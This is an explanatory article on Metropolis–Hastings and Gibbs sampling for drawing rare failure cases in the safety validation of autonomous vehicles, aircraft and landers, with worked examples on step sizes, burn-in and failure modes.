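# Gibbs and Metropolis–Hastings sampling for generating rare-event test cases in safety validation

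## Why rare failures are hard to sample

Metropolis–Hastings and Gibbs sampling are methods for drawing random samples from a probability distribution that can't be sampled directly. In safety validation, the testing of systems whose failures can kill people or destroy property, engineers use them to generate test cases in which the system fails, with each failure appearing in about the same proportion as it would among failures in operation. These methods are needed because a system that reaches validation usually works, so simulating ordinary conditions mostly produces successes and reveals little about how the system fails.

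### A left turn in traffic

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, simulated a self-driving car turning left onto a two-lane road while another car approaches. The *system under test* is the turning car's driving policy, a set of rules that uses the other car's speed and turn signal to judge whether there is time to cross. Every 0.18 seconds, the simulator draws one of seven events for the other driver. Nothing unusual happens with probability 0.976. A medium speed-up and a medium slow-down each have probability 0.01. A hard speed-up, a hard slow-down, flipping the turn signal and changing plans about turning each have probability 0.001.

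A *disturbance*, written x, is everything random that the tester feeds the system in one test, which here is the whole sequence of draws. The *disturbance model* p(x) gives the probability of each disturbance in operation. In this example, it is a product over time steps, so a particular ten-step sequence with one hard acceleration and nine uneventful steps has probability 0.976⁹ × 0.001, or about 0.0008. There are 7¹⁰ possible ten-step sequences, or about 282 million. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* mentions sensor noise and weather as other common disturbances. Fixing x leaves nothing random, so the same x always produces the same run.

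The disturbance probabilities may be inaccurate. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer had no road data to fit them to and chose simple values that make large disturbances rare. Every likelihood and failure rate computed from a disturbance model depends on choices like these.

A failure in this experiment is a collision. Testers measure how close a safe run came to one using a *robustness* ρ(x), which is positive for safe runs and zero or negative for failures. For collisions, this is usually the miss distance, the smallest gap between the vehicles during the run. Testers can also compute a robustness for more complicated failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. To compute the robustness,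 one can take the larger of the two margins (horizontal distance minus 500, vertical distance minus 100) at each instant, then find the smallest of these values over the flight. Aircraft 700 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically have margins of 200 and −40, so the value at that instant is 200.

### Four tasks

With these pieces in place, a tester can want four different things.

- *Falsification* looks for any x with ρ(x) ≤ 0. One collision is enough, however far-fetched.
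- *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the x with the highest p(x) among those that fail.
- *Failure probability estimation* asks for P_F, the chance that a disturbance drawn from p(x) causes failure.
- *Sampling the failure distribution* asks for many failures, each turning up as often as its share of all the failures that would occur in operation.

The survey by Corso, Moss and colleagues lists only the first three. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook that MIT Press has scheduled for November 2026, likewise put falsification and failure probability estimation under the heading of sampling-based failure analysis. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, treat the distribution over failures as a thing to estimate for its own sake. That is the task for which Metropolis–Hastings and Gibbs sampling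 are made, and its object has a short definition:

p_F(x) = 1[ρ(x) ≤ 0] · p(x) / P_F

The symbol 1[ρ(x) ≤ 0] equals one when x causes failure and zero otherwise, so the numerator equals the disturbance model p where the system fails and zero everywhere else. The numerator's total is P_F, a tiny number, and dividing by P_F, called the *normalising constant*, makes the total one. Among failures, p_F preserves the proportions of p, so if one collision is ten times as likely as another on the road, it is also ten times as likely under p_F.

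*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses a problem small enough to solve exactly, adapted from earlier work by Sinha and colleagues. The disturbance has two coordinates, x₀ and x₁, drawn independently from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The system fails when |x₀| ≥ 3 and x₁ ≥ 3, which gives the robustness ρ(x) = 3 − min(|x₀|, x₁). On a plane, the failures fill the upper-left and upper-right corners. Each corner is a *failure mode*, a region of failing disturbances separated from other such regions by safe ones.

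A standard Gaussian exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, and its absolute value exceeds 3 with probability 0.0027. The failure probability is therefore P_F = 0.0027 × 0.00135 ≈ 3.64 × 10⁻⁶. Delecki and colleagues report 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ from ten million random draws, which is about ten times too high. That many draws should yield about 36 failures, give or take 6, so chance cannot explain the difference. An error in the exponent could, since 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ is well within sampling error.

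The four tasks have different answers on this problem. Finding the failure at (5, 4) is enough for falsification, though a disturbance that extreme would hardly ever happen. The most likely failures are (3, 3) and (−3, 3), which are equally likely by symmetry, and an optimiser that returns one provides no information about the other. The failure probability is 3.64 × 10⁻⁶. Samples from the failure distribution split evenly between the two corners and cluster near the boundary: the average |x₁| among failures is about 3.28, and only one failure in 43 has |x₁| above 4. An engineer needs these samples to learn what typically goes wrong and in how many ways.

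### The price of plain random sampling

The obvious approach, plain Monte Carlo, is to draw n disturbances from p(x), run all n tests and keep the failures. These failures are exact, independent samples from p_F, and the fraction of tests that fail estimates P_F. The only drawback is that the method needs many tests when failures are rare.

Score each test one if it fails and zero if it passes. A single score has mean P_F and variance P_F(1 − P_F). The average of n independent scores has the same mean and a variance n times smaller, so its standard deviation is √(P_F(1 − P_F)/n). What matters for a tiny probability is the size of this error compared with P_F itself. Dividing by P_F gives

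relative error = √((1 − P_F) / (n · P_F))

For rare failures, 1 − P_F is practically one, and n · P_F is the expected number of failures. The relative error is about one over the square root of that number, so a 10% error requires about a hundred failures, however many samples that takes. The formula does not depend on the number of coordinates in x or the complexity of the system, so researchers still use plain Monte Carlo as the reference for checking more sophisticated methods.

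The table applies the formula to five simulated problems. The failure rates for the left turn come from Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, who also ran a version with four other cars. The rates for the aircraft and the lander come from Delecki and colleagues. For the two-corner problem, the table uses the exact rate.

| Problem | Failure probability | Tests for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn, one other car | 8 × 10⁻³ | 12,400 |
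| Left turn, four other cars | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 91,000 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 910,000 |
| Two-corner problem | 3.64 × 10⁻⁶ | 27 million |
| Lunar lander | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 179 million |

A computer can draw 27 million pairs of Gaussian numbers very quickly, but simulating a machine takes longer. In a lunar lander simulation, a controller steers a craft towards a landing pad while noise corrupts its readings of horizontal position and orientation over 200 time steps, so each disturbance consists of 400 numbers. The controller fails when the craft comes down outside the pad. Delecki and colleagues wanted 1,000 true failures to evaluate their own method, a generative neural network trained to produce failures. Collecting them took 2 × 10⁹ runs and the equivalent of 520 days on a single 4.5 GHz processor core. Each run took only about 22 milliseconds, but each failure took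 about 12.5 hours to find. If each run took a minute, even the 179 million tests in the table would occupy one core for about 340 years.

A tester who runs only 100,000 tests of the two-corner problem has about a 69% chance of seeing no failures, and the estimate of P_F is then exactly zero. Engineers often respond by manually steering the simulation towards conditions they already suspect. Lipkis and Agogino (2025) point out in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* that this can miss failure modes that neither the developers nor the testers foresaw.

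### Importance sampling and its unreachable ideal

*Importance sampling* makes the pushing systematic. The tester draws disturbances from some other distribution q(x) that favours failures, then corrects for the favouritism with a weight. The correction rests on multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral that defines the failure probability:

P_F = ∫ 1[ρ(x) ≤ 0] p(x) dx = ∫ 1[ρ(x) ≤ 0] · (p(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx

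The right-hand side is an average over draws from q. Each failing draw counts p(x)/q(x) instead of one, and each safe draw counts zero. A failure that is a thousand times more likely under q than under p therefore counts as 1/1000. The identity holds for any q that gives some probability to every failure that p allows.

How well importance sampling works depends on q. If q is p_F, every draw fails and has weight p(x)/p_F(x), which equals P_F by the definition of p_F. The weights do not vary, so a single test would give P_F exactly. This makes p_F the ideal distribution for importance sampling, but the tester cannot use it this way, because computing the weight requires p_F(x), which depends on P_F, the unknown being estimated. Lipkis and Agogino write that the ideal distribution "is not directly realizable".

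Testers therefore use an approximation, and a poor one can produce improbable failures and unreliable estimates. In the left-turn study, one of the baselines drew all seven events with equal probability. Collisions rose from 0.8% to 5% of runs, but they contained so many rare events that the average log-likelihood of their disturbances fell from −0.31 to −5.29. The weights also vary widely. Under this q, an uneventful step multiplies the weight by 0.976 × 7, or about 6.8, and a hard acceleration multiplies it by 0.007. A ten-step collision with one hard acceleration and nine uneventful steps therefore weighs about 9 × 10¹¹ times as much as one with five of each. When weights differ that much, a few draws determine nearly the whole estimate. Longer sequences make the weights differ even more, since every step contributes another factor.

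The two-corner problem also allows an error that is harder to notice. Let q be a Gaussian of the same width centred on (3, 3). A quarter of its draws land in the right-hand corner, and about 1,800 draws are enough to estimate that corner's probability to within 10%, where plain Monte Carlo would need 55 million. But the left-hand corner receives only about one draw in two billion, so a tester who runs a few thousand draws will almost certainly report a failure probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with a small error bar. Adding a second Gaussian at (−3, 3) would fix this, but the tester would need to know about the second corner already to think of adding it.

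### Drawing from p_F without knowing P_F

A *Markov chain* is a sequence of random states in which the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose a chain has two states, A and B. At each step it moves from A to B with probability 0.1 and from B to A with probability 0.3, and otherwise stays where it is. In the long run it spends three quarters of its time in A, wherever it began. At those proportions, each step moves 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 of the probability from A to B and 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 back, so the proportions stay the same. A distribution that a step of the chain leaves unchanged is a *stationary distribution*. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family that includes Metropolis–Hastings and Gibbs sampling, the tester first chooses the distribution, here p_F, and then builds moves that leave it unchanged. If the chain can also reach every part of that distribution, its states will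 in the long run serve as samples from it.

Such moves do not require P_F because they only compare one disturbance with another. For a failing disturbance x and a candidate x′, P_F cancels in the ratio p_F(x′)/p_F(x), leaving p(x′)/p(x) if x′ also fails and zero if it does not. The tester can compute this ratio because p is the disturbance model and one simulator run is enough to check whether x′ fails. In the two-corner problem, a step from (3, 3) to (3.5, 3.2) has a ratio of about 0.11, and a step from (3, 3) to (2.9, 3) has a ratio of zero because the second point is safe. The Metropolis–Hastings acceptance rule converts this ratio into the probability of making the move.

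Consecutive states of a chain resemble each other, so a thousand steps provide less information than a thousand independent failures would. Because P_F cancels in the acceptance ratio, estimating it from a chain requires additional methods. JuliaCon's *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), a conference talk based on the textbook, includes Markov chain estimates of failure probability in a case study of two aircraft on a collision course, where observation errors can mislead the controller that should keep them apart. The acceptance ratio has zero in its denominator at a safe starting point, so a chain that targets p_F directly must start from a disturbance that already causes failure, which a person or another algorithm has to find.

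## The Metropolis–Hastings sampler applied to failures

Geyer, in *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, traces Metropolis–Hastings sampling to a 1953 simulation of a liquid in equilibrium with its vapour. Nicholas Metropolis and his colleagues at Los Alamos realised that they did not have to simulate the molecules' real motion, because any Markov chain with the same equilibrium distribution would work. In 1970 Hastings extended their acceptance rule to a wider class of moves. In safety validation, the equilibrium distribution is p_F, and the chain moves from one failing disturbance to another.

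### One step of the chain

The tester chooses a *proposal* g(x′|x), the probability of suggesting x′ when the chain is at x. Starting from a known failure x, the tester then repeats four steps.

1. Draw a candidate x′ from g(x′|x).
2. Run the simulator on x′. If the run is safe, stay at x.
3. If the run fails, move to x′ with the probability α given below, and otherwise stay at x.
4. Record the current state, whether or not it is new.

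The acceptance probability is

α(x → x′) = min(1, p_F(x′) g(x|x′) / (p_F(x) g(x′|x)))

When x and x′ are both failures, P_F cancels, so p_F(x′)/p_F(x) equals p(x′)/p(x). The simplest proposal is a *random walk*, which adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of x. A step from x to x′ is then as likely as the step back, so the two g terms cancel as well. In the two-corner problem of the previous section, failure means |x₀| ≥ 3 and x₁ ≥ 3. If the chain is at a typical failure, (3.3, 3.3), it always accepts a candidate at (3.1, 3.2), which is also a failure and is likelier than the current state. A candidate at (3.6, 3.1) is a failure too, but it is only 0.67 times as likely as the current state, so the chain accepts it with probability 0.67. A candidate at (2.9, 3.4) is safe, so the chain rejects it and stays at (3.3, 3.3).

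Hastings added the ratio g(x|x′)/g(x′|x), which matters when the proposal favours some states over others. In the left-turn simulation, a tester might propose a whole new sequence of driver events drawn from p. Then g(x′|x) is p(x′) and g(x|x′) is p(x). These cancel the p terms in the acceptance ratio, so the chain accepts every candidate that ends in a collision. Without the correction, the chain would favour likely sequences both when proposing them and when accepting them.

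The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a system has only two failing disturbances, A and B, with A three times as likely, and the candidate is always the other one. From B the chain always moves. From A it moves one time in three, so it stays at A for three steps on average and spends three quarters of its time there, which matches A's share of the failure probability. A tester who records only the accepted moves gets A, B, A, B and concludes that the two failures are equally common. Lipkis and Agogino avoid this by appending the current state to the sample after every candidate.

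### Detailed balance

To see why the rule works, suppose the chain's states already follow p_F. For two different failures x and x′, the probability that the chain is at x and then moves to x′ is p_F(x) g(x′|x) α(x → x′). Multiplying the first two factors into the minimum gives

p_F(x) g(x′|x) α(x → x′) = min(p_F(x) g(x′|x), p_F(x′) g(x|x′))

Swapping x and x′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the left-hand side must also equal p_F(x′) g(x|x′) α(x′ → x). As much probability therefore flows from x to x′ as flows back, a property called *detailed balance*. The chain with states A and B in the previous section also had this property, with 0.075 flowing each way. When we sum the flows over all x, each failure x′ gains as much probability as it loses, and rejected moves shift none. So p_F is a stationary distribution of the chain.

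A chain can satisfy detailed balance without ever leaving its initial state, as happens when the proposal always suggests the current state. How fast the chain moves, and whether it reaches every failure, depends on the proposal distribution g.

### Paying for safe candidates

Every safe candidate uses a simulator run and leaves the chain where it was. With a random walk of unit steps from (3.3, 3.3), 62% of the candidates are safe.

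Testers can avoid some of these runs by reversing the order of the two tests. The ratio p(x′)/p(x) takes almost no computation, so a program can draw its random number first, discard the candidates that fail the probability test, and simulate only the rest. This produces the same chain with, in the example, a little over half the runs. Lipkis and Agogino's published algorithm checks for failure first, so it simulates every candidate.

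The rule also requires the chain to start at a failing point. If a tester instead starts it at a safe point and keeps it there until a candidate fails, finding the first failure can take as long as it does with plain Monte Carlo. In the two-corner problem, for example, a unit random walk held at (0, 0) draws its candidates from the disturbance model itself, so the first failure takes about 275,000 runs on average.

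### How far to step

Small steps mostly land on other nearby failures, so the chain accepts many of them but moves slowly. Large steps would move the chain further, but most are rejected. The table gives two probabilities for a single random-walk step from (3.3, 3.3), both derived from the Gaussian formulas. The step size is the standard deviation of the noise added to each coordinate.

| Step size | Chance of accepting a candidate | Chance of moving to the other corner |
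|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 42% | 3 × 10⁻⁹⁸ |
| 1 | 6% | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 0.3% | 1 × 10⁻³ |

With unit steps, the chain must jump 6.3 standard deviations in x₀ without dropping x₁ below 3 to reach the left-hand corner. A candidate lands there with probability 9 × 10⁻¹¹, and the chain accepts a little under half of those candidates. The odds vary somewhat with the starting point, but averaged over the right-hand corner, the chain needs more than ten billion runs to cross once. Plain Monte Carlo hits the left-hand corner about once in 550,000 runs, so this chain is more than ten thousand times slower at discovering the second failure mode.

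With steps of 3, the chain crosses between the corners about once in 1,600 runs. It accepts only about one candidate in 125, but still collects a thousand distinct failures in about 125,000 runs, where plain Monte Carlo would need 275 million. However, 3 is a good choice because the corners lie about six units apart, which a tester wouldn't normally know. A tester with full knowledge could do even better by flipping the sign of x₀, a move that crosses every time and always passes the acceptance test.

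Tuning the step size by acceptance rate makes this worse. A common rule of thumb for random walks is to adjust the step until the chain accepts about one candidate in four, which in this problem means a step between 0.3 and 1. Steps in that range are sensible for exploring the right-hand corner, but none of them gives the chain a realistic chance of leaving it.

### Why many dimensions make it harder

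The two-corner problem has two coordinates, while the lunar lander disturbance has 400. In a standard Gaussian with d coordinates, a random walk changes log p(x) by an amount that grows with d, even if each coordinate moves only a little. Neal, Roberts and Yuen (2012), in *Optimal scaling of random walk Metropolis algorithms with discontinuous target densities*, summarise the earlier theory for smooth distributions of this kind. The best step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the chain then accepts 23.4% of candidates, and the number of steps needed to explore the distribution grows in proportion to d. For 400 Gaussian coordinates, the best step size is about 0.12. A step size of 1 would give an acceptance rate of around 10⁻²³, even before the sampler rejects candidates that are safe.

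The failure distribution drops abruptly to zero at the boundary of failure. Neal and colleagues analyzed how such a drop affects sampling from distributions confined to a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Suppose the distribution is uniform and each proposal moves every coordinate by a uniformly random amount of up to l/d in either direction. A coordinate is within reach of a wall with probability 2l/d, and from there it steps outside a quarter of the time. All d coordinates therefore stay inside with probability (1 − l/(2d))^d, which approaches e^(−l/2) as d grows. The tester wants to maximize the average squared distance moved per proposal, which is proportional to l²e^(−l/2) for large d. The maximum is at l = 4, where the acceptance rate is e⁻², or about 13.5%.

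The lower acceptance rate matters less than the step size, which now shrinks as 1/d instead of 1/√d. The number of steps needed to explore the cube therefore grows as d². Ignoring constants, 400 coordinates require 160,000 steps, compared with 400 steps for a smooth distribution. Neal and colleagues also found that changing only some of the coordinates at each step is faster on such targets, which favours the Gibbs approach.

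The d² result does not apply to every failure distribution. The cube is a hard case because a candidate must stay within two separate limits on every coordinate at once. According to the same paper, the 1/√d step and the 23.4% acceptance rate still hold when the constraint is a sphere. The lander fails if it comes down outside the pad, which is a single condition on all 400 numbers together, so its case is probably closer to the sphere. A failure that requires dozens of separate limits to be broken at once would behave more like the cube.

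### The Crank–Nicolson move

When p is a standard Gaussian, a different proposal removes the part of the problem that comes from p. The *preconditioned Crank–Nicolson* move, named after a scheme for solving differential equations, shrinks the current disturbance slightly and then adds fresh noise:

x′ = √(1 − s²) · x + s · ξ

Here ξ is a new draw from the standard Gaussian and s, between 0 and 1, sets the step size. If each coordinate of x has variance 1, the same coordinate of x′ has variance (1 − s²) + s², which is 1 again. Writing out the densities gives

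p(x) g(x′|x) ∝ exp(−(|x|² + |x′|² − 2√(1 − s²) x·x′) / (2s²))

The expression is symmetric in x and x′, so the acceptance ratio is one for every failing candidate and zero for every safe one. To decide whether to accept a candidate, the sampler therefore only has to check whether it is a failure.

Suppose an aircraft drifts up or down by a random amount each second, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and fails if it has lost at least 15 metres of height after five seconds. A typical failure loses about 15.3 metres. Starting from such a failure, the next candidate also fails with probability 0.28 when s = 0.3 and 0.86 when s = 0.1. These probabilities would stay the same if the flight lasted 500 seconds and the limit were 150 metres, which keeps the failure equally rare. In that longer flight, a random walk with steps of 0.3 would accept fewer than one candidate in a thousand.

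Eshra and Papakonstantinou (2025), in *Gradient-Free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation*, use the move for this stability on engineering problems with failure probabilities between about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁹ and often a hundred variables or more. They also name two weaknesses. One is that the shrinking pulls every candidate back towards ordinary conditions, so the farther out in the tail the failures lie, the smaller s must be for the candidate to keep failing.

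The sampler also struggles with several failure modes, as the two-corner problem confirms. From (3.3, 3.3), the Crank–Nicolson move reaches the left-hand corner most often when s = 1. At that setting, each candidate is drawn from p independently of the old disturbance, so the chain is plain Monte Carlo with repeats.

Eshra and Papakonstantinou address both weaknesses by finding failures before the chains start. They sample first from the disturbance model, or a widened version of it, and then in proportion to 1/p, which makes the least likely disturbances the most likely. The search therefore moves outwards quickly, and it continues until it has collected a set number of failures. They pick the chains' starting points at random from these failures, so the chains can start in several failure modes if the search found them. The chains then sample from a smoothed target.

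Testers can often meet the requirement that p be Gaussian by rewriting other disturbances as functions of Gaussian ones. For the left turn, they could draw one Gaussian number per time step and divide the real line into seven intervals, one for each driver event and with the same probability as that event. The interval containing the number would determine what the other driver does.

### Finding the first failure with reinforcement learning

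Lipkis and Agogino, at NASA Ames Research Center, find the starting failure using *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their method builds on *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a framework for finding the most likely path to a failure. The learner acts as the environment, choosing a disturbance at each time step, such as a gust or a sensor error, before the simulation advances.

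Its reward has three terms: the log-probability of the disturbance it chose, a measure of progress towards failure, and a bonus for reaching failure. The log-probabilities add up over the run to log p(x), so the most likely failing run should get the highest reward. Lipkis and Agogino pass the resulting disturbance x* to a random-walk chain, which then does not have to search for a failure. They draw each step Δx from p itself, made symmetric if necessary, so the steps are as large as the noise in operation. With standard Gaussian disturbances, this is the unit random walk in the table.

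An earlier version, *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023), used the learned behaviour to build an importance sampling distribution. The 2025 paper drops this approach because the weights are unstable and can produce an estimated probability above one.

The first of the two test problems is the drifting aircraft described above. Its control system has already failed, and it flies 50 metres at 10 metres per second while random Gaussian changes in altitude accumulate over five one-second steps. The sum of these changes is also Gaussian, so the failure probability can be calculated exactly as 9.852 × 10⁻¹². A learner that could see the altitude would solve this problem at once, so Lipkis and Agogino made it harder by letting the learner choose only the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each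 step. The learner ran for 10⁵ episodes.

They then estimated the failure probability with 10⁴ chains of 1,000 steps each, using *path sampling*, which links the disturbance model to the failure distribution through a series of intermediate targets. The estimate of ln P_F was −25.480 with a standard error of 0.575, against a true value of −25.343. This corresponds to a failure probability of 8.6 × 10⁻¹², within a factor of about 1.8 at one standard error. The procedure took 1.01 × 10⁷ runs. By the formula in the previous section, plain Monte Carlo would need about 3 × 10¹¹ runs for the same relative error, roughly 30,000 times as many.

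Across 1,000 random seeds, the estimates of ln P_F were too high by 0.695 standard errors on average, with a spread of 1.023 where an ideal estimator would have 1. Lipkis and Agogino suspect that the true offset is ln 2, or 0.693, but have not derived it. They note that the estimator is unbiased in theory and that the offset shrinks along with the standard error as samples accumulate.

In the second problem, the controller has a software bug. A multirotor must hover at the centre of a square that extends 1 unit in each direction, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs it. The controller corrects only the larger of the two displacements x and y, by a quarter of its size at each step, and does nothing when the vehicle is close enough to the centre. It should check that |x| + |y| is small, but a sign error makes it check ||x| − |y|| < 0.05, which is true all along the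 two diagonals. A vehicle that drifts onto a diagonal gets no correction and can wander out of the square. Testing x and y one at a time might not find the bug.

The learner here was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which took about 10⁴ training runs to learn to push the vehicle out along the diagonals. The chain then ran for 10⁷ steps and produced a large set of failures, while an equally large plain Monte Carlo experiment produced none. This is good evidence that the method finds a rare bug, but it left no independent failures to compare with the chain's output. The second problem, unlike the first, also has no exact answer, so the accuracy of the sampled failures, as opposed to the probability estimate, went largely unchecked.

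### Does a good seed remove burn-in?

Early states of a chain depend on where it started, so testers usually discard them as *burn-in*. Lipkis and Agogino claim that seeding makes this unnecessary and that the chain can "immediately generate valid, in-distribution system failures". The claim of validity is fairly safe because a chain that starts at a failure visits only failures, but it is much less clear whether those failures are in-distribution from the start.

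Geyer partly agrees with them. He regards burn-in as only one way to find a starting point, and not a very good one. His rule is that "any point you don't mind having in a sample is a good starting point", and he accepts starting at the peak of the distribution if the peak lies in a region of appreciable probability. That condition is hard to meet in high dimensions, because the most likely failure can look nothing like the failures that actually occur.

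For the drifting aircraft, the most likely failure is five drops of exactly 3 metres. Real failures have an average drop of about 3.1 metres, with individual drops varying around it by about 0.9 metres, so five equal drops are unusual but plausible. A chain started at this failure accepts about 1.4% of its candidates until it first moves, so on average about the first 70 entries in the sample are copies of the seed. These copies have a negligible effect on a run of ten million steps.

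The comparison changes with 400 coordinates. If failure depends on one combination of them, the likeliest failure has zero disturbance in every other direction, so the sensors are noiseless apart from one perfectly coordinated error. Real failures have ordinary noise in the other 399 directions, and each is about 10⁸⁷ times less likely than this seed. If a random walk draws its steps from p, each of those directions multiplies the chance of acceptance by 1/√2, bringing it to about 10⁻⁶⁰. The chain would never leave the seed, so the tester's ten million samples would all be the same failure.

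Smaller steps or the Crank–Nicolson move would free the chain, but the noise would then have to build up. With s = 0.1, the chain needs about 460 accepted moves to restore 99% of the missing variance, and these early states are burn-in. Neal and colleagues cite an analysis of Gaussian targets in which leaving the peak takes much less time than exploring the distribution afterwards. A seed at the peak is therefore still useful, and it makes burn-in much shorter than starting from a failure far out in the tail would.

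A sharp corner is a worse place to start a chain. The most likely failure in the two-corner problem is (3, 3), at the tip of the failure region, and three quarters of all small steps from it lead to safe points. Neal and colleagues describe the same difficulty for their cube, where a chain that starts almost exactly in a corner has to step inwards in every coordinate at once. With 100 coordinates, the chance of that is below 10⁻³⁰. They call the example pathological, but an optimiser that looks for the most likely failure tends to end up at such points, because that failure usually lies on the boundary and may lie on several boundaries at once.

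Lipkis and Agogino's own results also count against the strong claim that seeding eliminates burn-in. They note in the caption to their multirotor samples that imperfections and asymmetries from the learned policy are still visible and that the chain gradually smooths them out. The true failure distribution should be symmetric, because the noise has no preferred direction and the controller treats all four arms of the diagonals alike. The visible asymmetry therefore means that the chain had not yet reached that distribution. Lipkis and Agogino also suggest reusing a trained learner after the noise model changes and letting burn-in correct the mismatch. This is reasonable, but it relies on the burn-in that seeding was supposed to eliminate.

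Even a chain started from a perfectly typical seed can miss a whole failure mode. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* warns that searches for a single failure tend to settle on one trajectory, often the most extreme or the most likely. In the two-corner problem, such a search might return (3, 3), and the chain would then sample the right-hand corner well, but only that corner, for ten billion runs. The distribution of x₁ would still be exactly right. Geyer calls this *pseudo-convergence*, in which the chain appears to have settled but has covered only the part of the distribution where it began.

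The drifting aircraft could not have revealed the problem because it has only one way to fail. Lipkis and Agogino argue that their learner can represent several failure modes, since it learns a response to every state of the simulation and different starting states can lead it to different failures. A tester could seed one chain from each failure, which would show that the modes exist but not how common they are. If the left-hand corner began at x₀ = −3.5 instead of −3, it would contain about 15% of the failures, but two equally long chains, one in each corner, would draw 50% of their samples from it.

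## The Gibbs sampler: changing one variable at a time

The Gibbs sampler holds all but one coordinate of the disturbance fixed and redraws the remaining one from all the values that would still cause failure. It has no step size, so the new value can be any distance from the old one. In the two-corner problem, where failure means |x₀| ≥ 3 and x₁ ≥ 3, half of the redraws of x₀ land in the other corner. A random walk with unit steps takes more than ten billion runs to cross between the corners. Stuart and Donald Geman described the method in 1984, and it is named after the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs.

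### The full conditional

The *full conditional* of a coordinate xᵢ is its distribution when all the other coordinates keep their current values. For the failure distribution, it is

p_F(xᵢ | the rest) = 1[ρ(x) ≤ 0] · p(xᵢ | the rest) / c

where c is the chance that a value drawn from p(xᵢ | the rest) causes failure. In other words, the tester takes the disturbance model for that one coordinate, deletes the values that make the run safe and rescales what remains. If the coordinates are independent under the disturbance model, p(xᵢ | the rest) is simply p(xᵢ).

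Suppose the chain is at (3.3, 3.3). The full conditional of x₁ is a standard Gaussian restricted to x₁ ≥ 3, and half of its draws fall below about 3.2. The full conditional of x₀ is a standard Gaussian restricted to x₀ ≤ −3 or x₀ ≥ 3, with half the probability in each tail.

A Gibbs update replaces xᵢ with a draw from its full conditional. The tester can update the coordinates in a fixed order, where one full pass is called a *sweep*, or pick one at random each time. With random picks, about 37% of the numbers in a 400-number disturbance have still not changed after 400 updates. Both methods leave p_F unchanged because each update does.

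This follows from the Metropolis–Hastings rule, of which the Gibbs update is a special case. Write c_F(xᵢ) for the full conditional and m for the total of p_F over all values of xᵢ with the rest fixed, so that p_F(x) = m · c_F(xᵢ). The proposal draws the new value from the full conditional, so g(x′|x) = c_F(xᵢ′) and g(x|x′) = c_F(xᵢ). The acceptance ratio is then

p_F(x′) g(x|x′) / (p_F(x) g(x′|x)) = m · c_F(xᵢ′) · c_F(xᵢ) / (m · c_F(xᵢ) · c_F(xᵢ′)) = 1

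The chain therefore accepts every move. In the two-corner problem, a full sweep also produces a failure that is independent of the previous one, because the failing values of x₀ are the same for every failing value of x₁, and vice versa.

### Finding the values that fail

The tester knows p but has to run the simulator to find which values of xᵢ cause failure. Suppose the chain is at (3.3, 3.3) and x₁ is to be updated next. A run at x₁ = 0 is safe, so the boundary lies between 0 and 3.3. The tester halves the gap repeatedly, with runs at 1.65, 2.48, 2.89, 3.09 and 2.99, and finds that the boundary is between 2.99 and 3.09. A run at 8 fails, so the tester treats every value above the boundary as a failure. A run at −8 is safe, which suggests that no negative value causes failure.

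Knowing the boundary only to within 0.1 need not distort the sample. The tester can draw x₁ from the Gaussian restricted to values above 2.99, the lower end of the bracket, then simulate the test case and redraw if it is safe. About 97% of these draws fail, and the failing draws follow the full conditional exactly.

This update takes about nine runs. An update of x₀ takes about 16, because it has to find two boundaries. A sweep therefore takes about 25 runs and produces one independent failure, while plain Monte Carlo needs about 275,000 runs to produce one.

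The number of runs per sweep grows with the number of coordinates. At nine runs per coordinate, one sweep through the lunar lander's 400 numbers takes 3,600 runs, or about 80 seconds at the 22 milliseconds per run that Delecki and colleagues' figures imply. That is far less than the 12.5 hours plain Monte Carlo takes to find each failure, but one sweep rarely produces an independent failure in such a problem.

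The search is less reliable when the failing values form several intervals. If it stops at the first boundary on either side, the chain can only move within its current interval. Detailed balance still holds because the search finds the same interval from every point inside it. But in the two-corner problem, the chain would never leave the corner where it started.

A search that sometimes finds the other intervals can be worse than one that never does. Suppose one coordinate causes failure between 2 and 2.5 and again from 3 upwards. Starting from 2.2, the tester tries 8, which fails, and so includes everything above 2 in the range to draw from. The next draw may be 3.6. From there, the halving procedure tests 0, 1.8 and 2.7, which are all safe, and places the start of the failure range near 3. The chain can therefore move from 2.2 to 3.6 in one update but cannot move back. This breaks detailed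 balance, and the sample will contain too few failures from the lower interval.

Testing the same grid of values at every update, regardless of the chain's position, mostly fixes this. A grid from −6 to 6 in steps of 0.25 takes 49 runs per update and finds every interval wider than 0.25, but it can miss narrower ones.

### Why the choice of variables matters

Now suppose the left-hand corner is in the lower left of the plane instead of the upper left, so that the system fails when x₀ and x₁ are both at least 3 or both at most −3. The failure probability is still 3.64 × 10⁻⁶, and each corner still contains half of it. But with x₁ fixed at 3.3, the system fails only if x₀ is at least 3. The same restriction applies to x₁ when x₀ is fixed, so the chain never leaves the corner it starts in, even though every update is exact and every sample is a failure.

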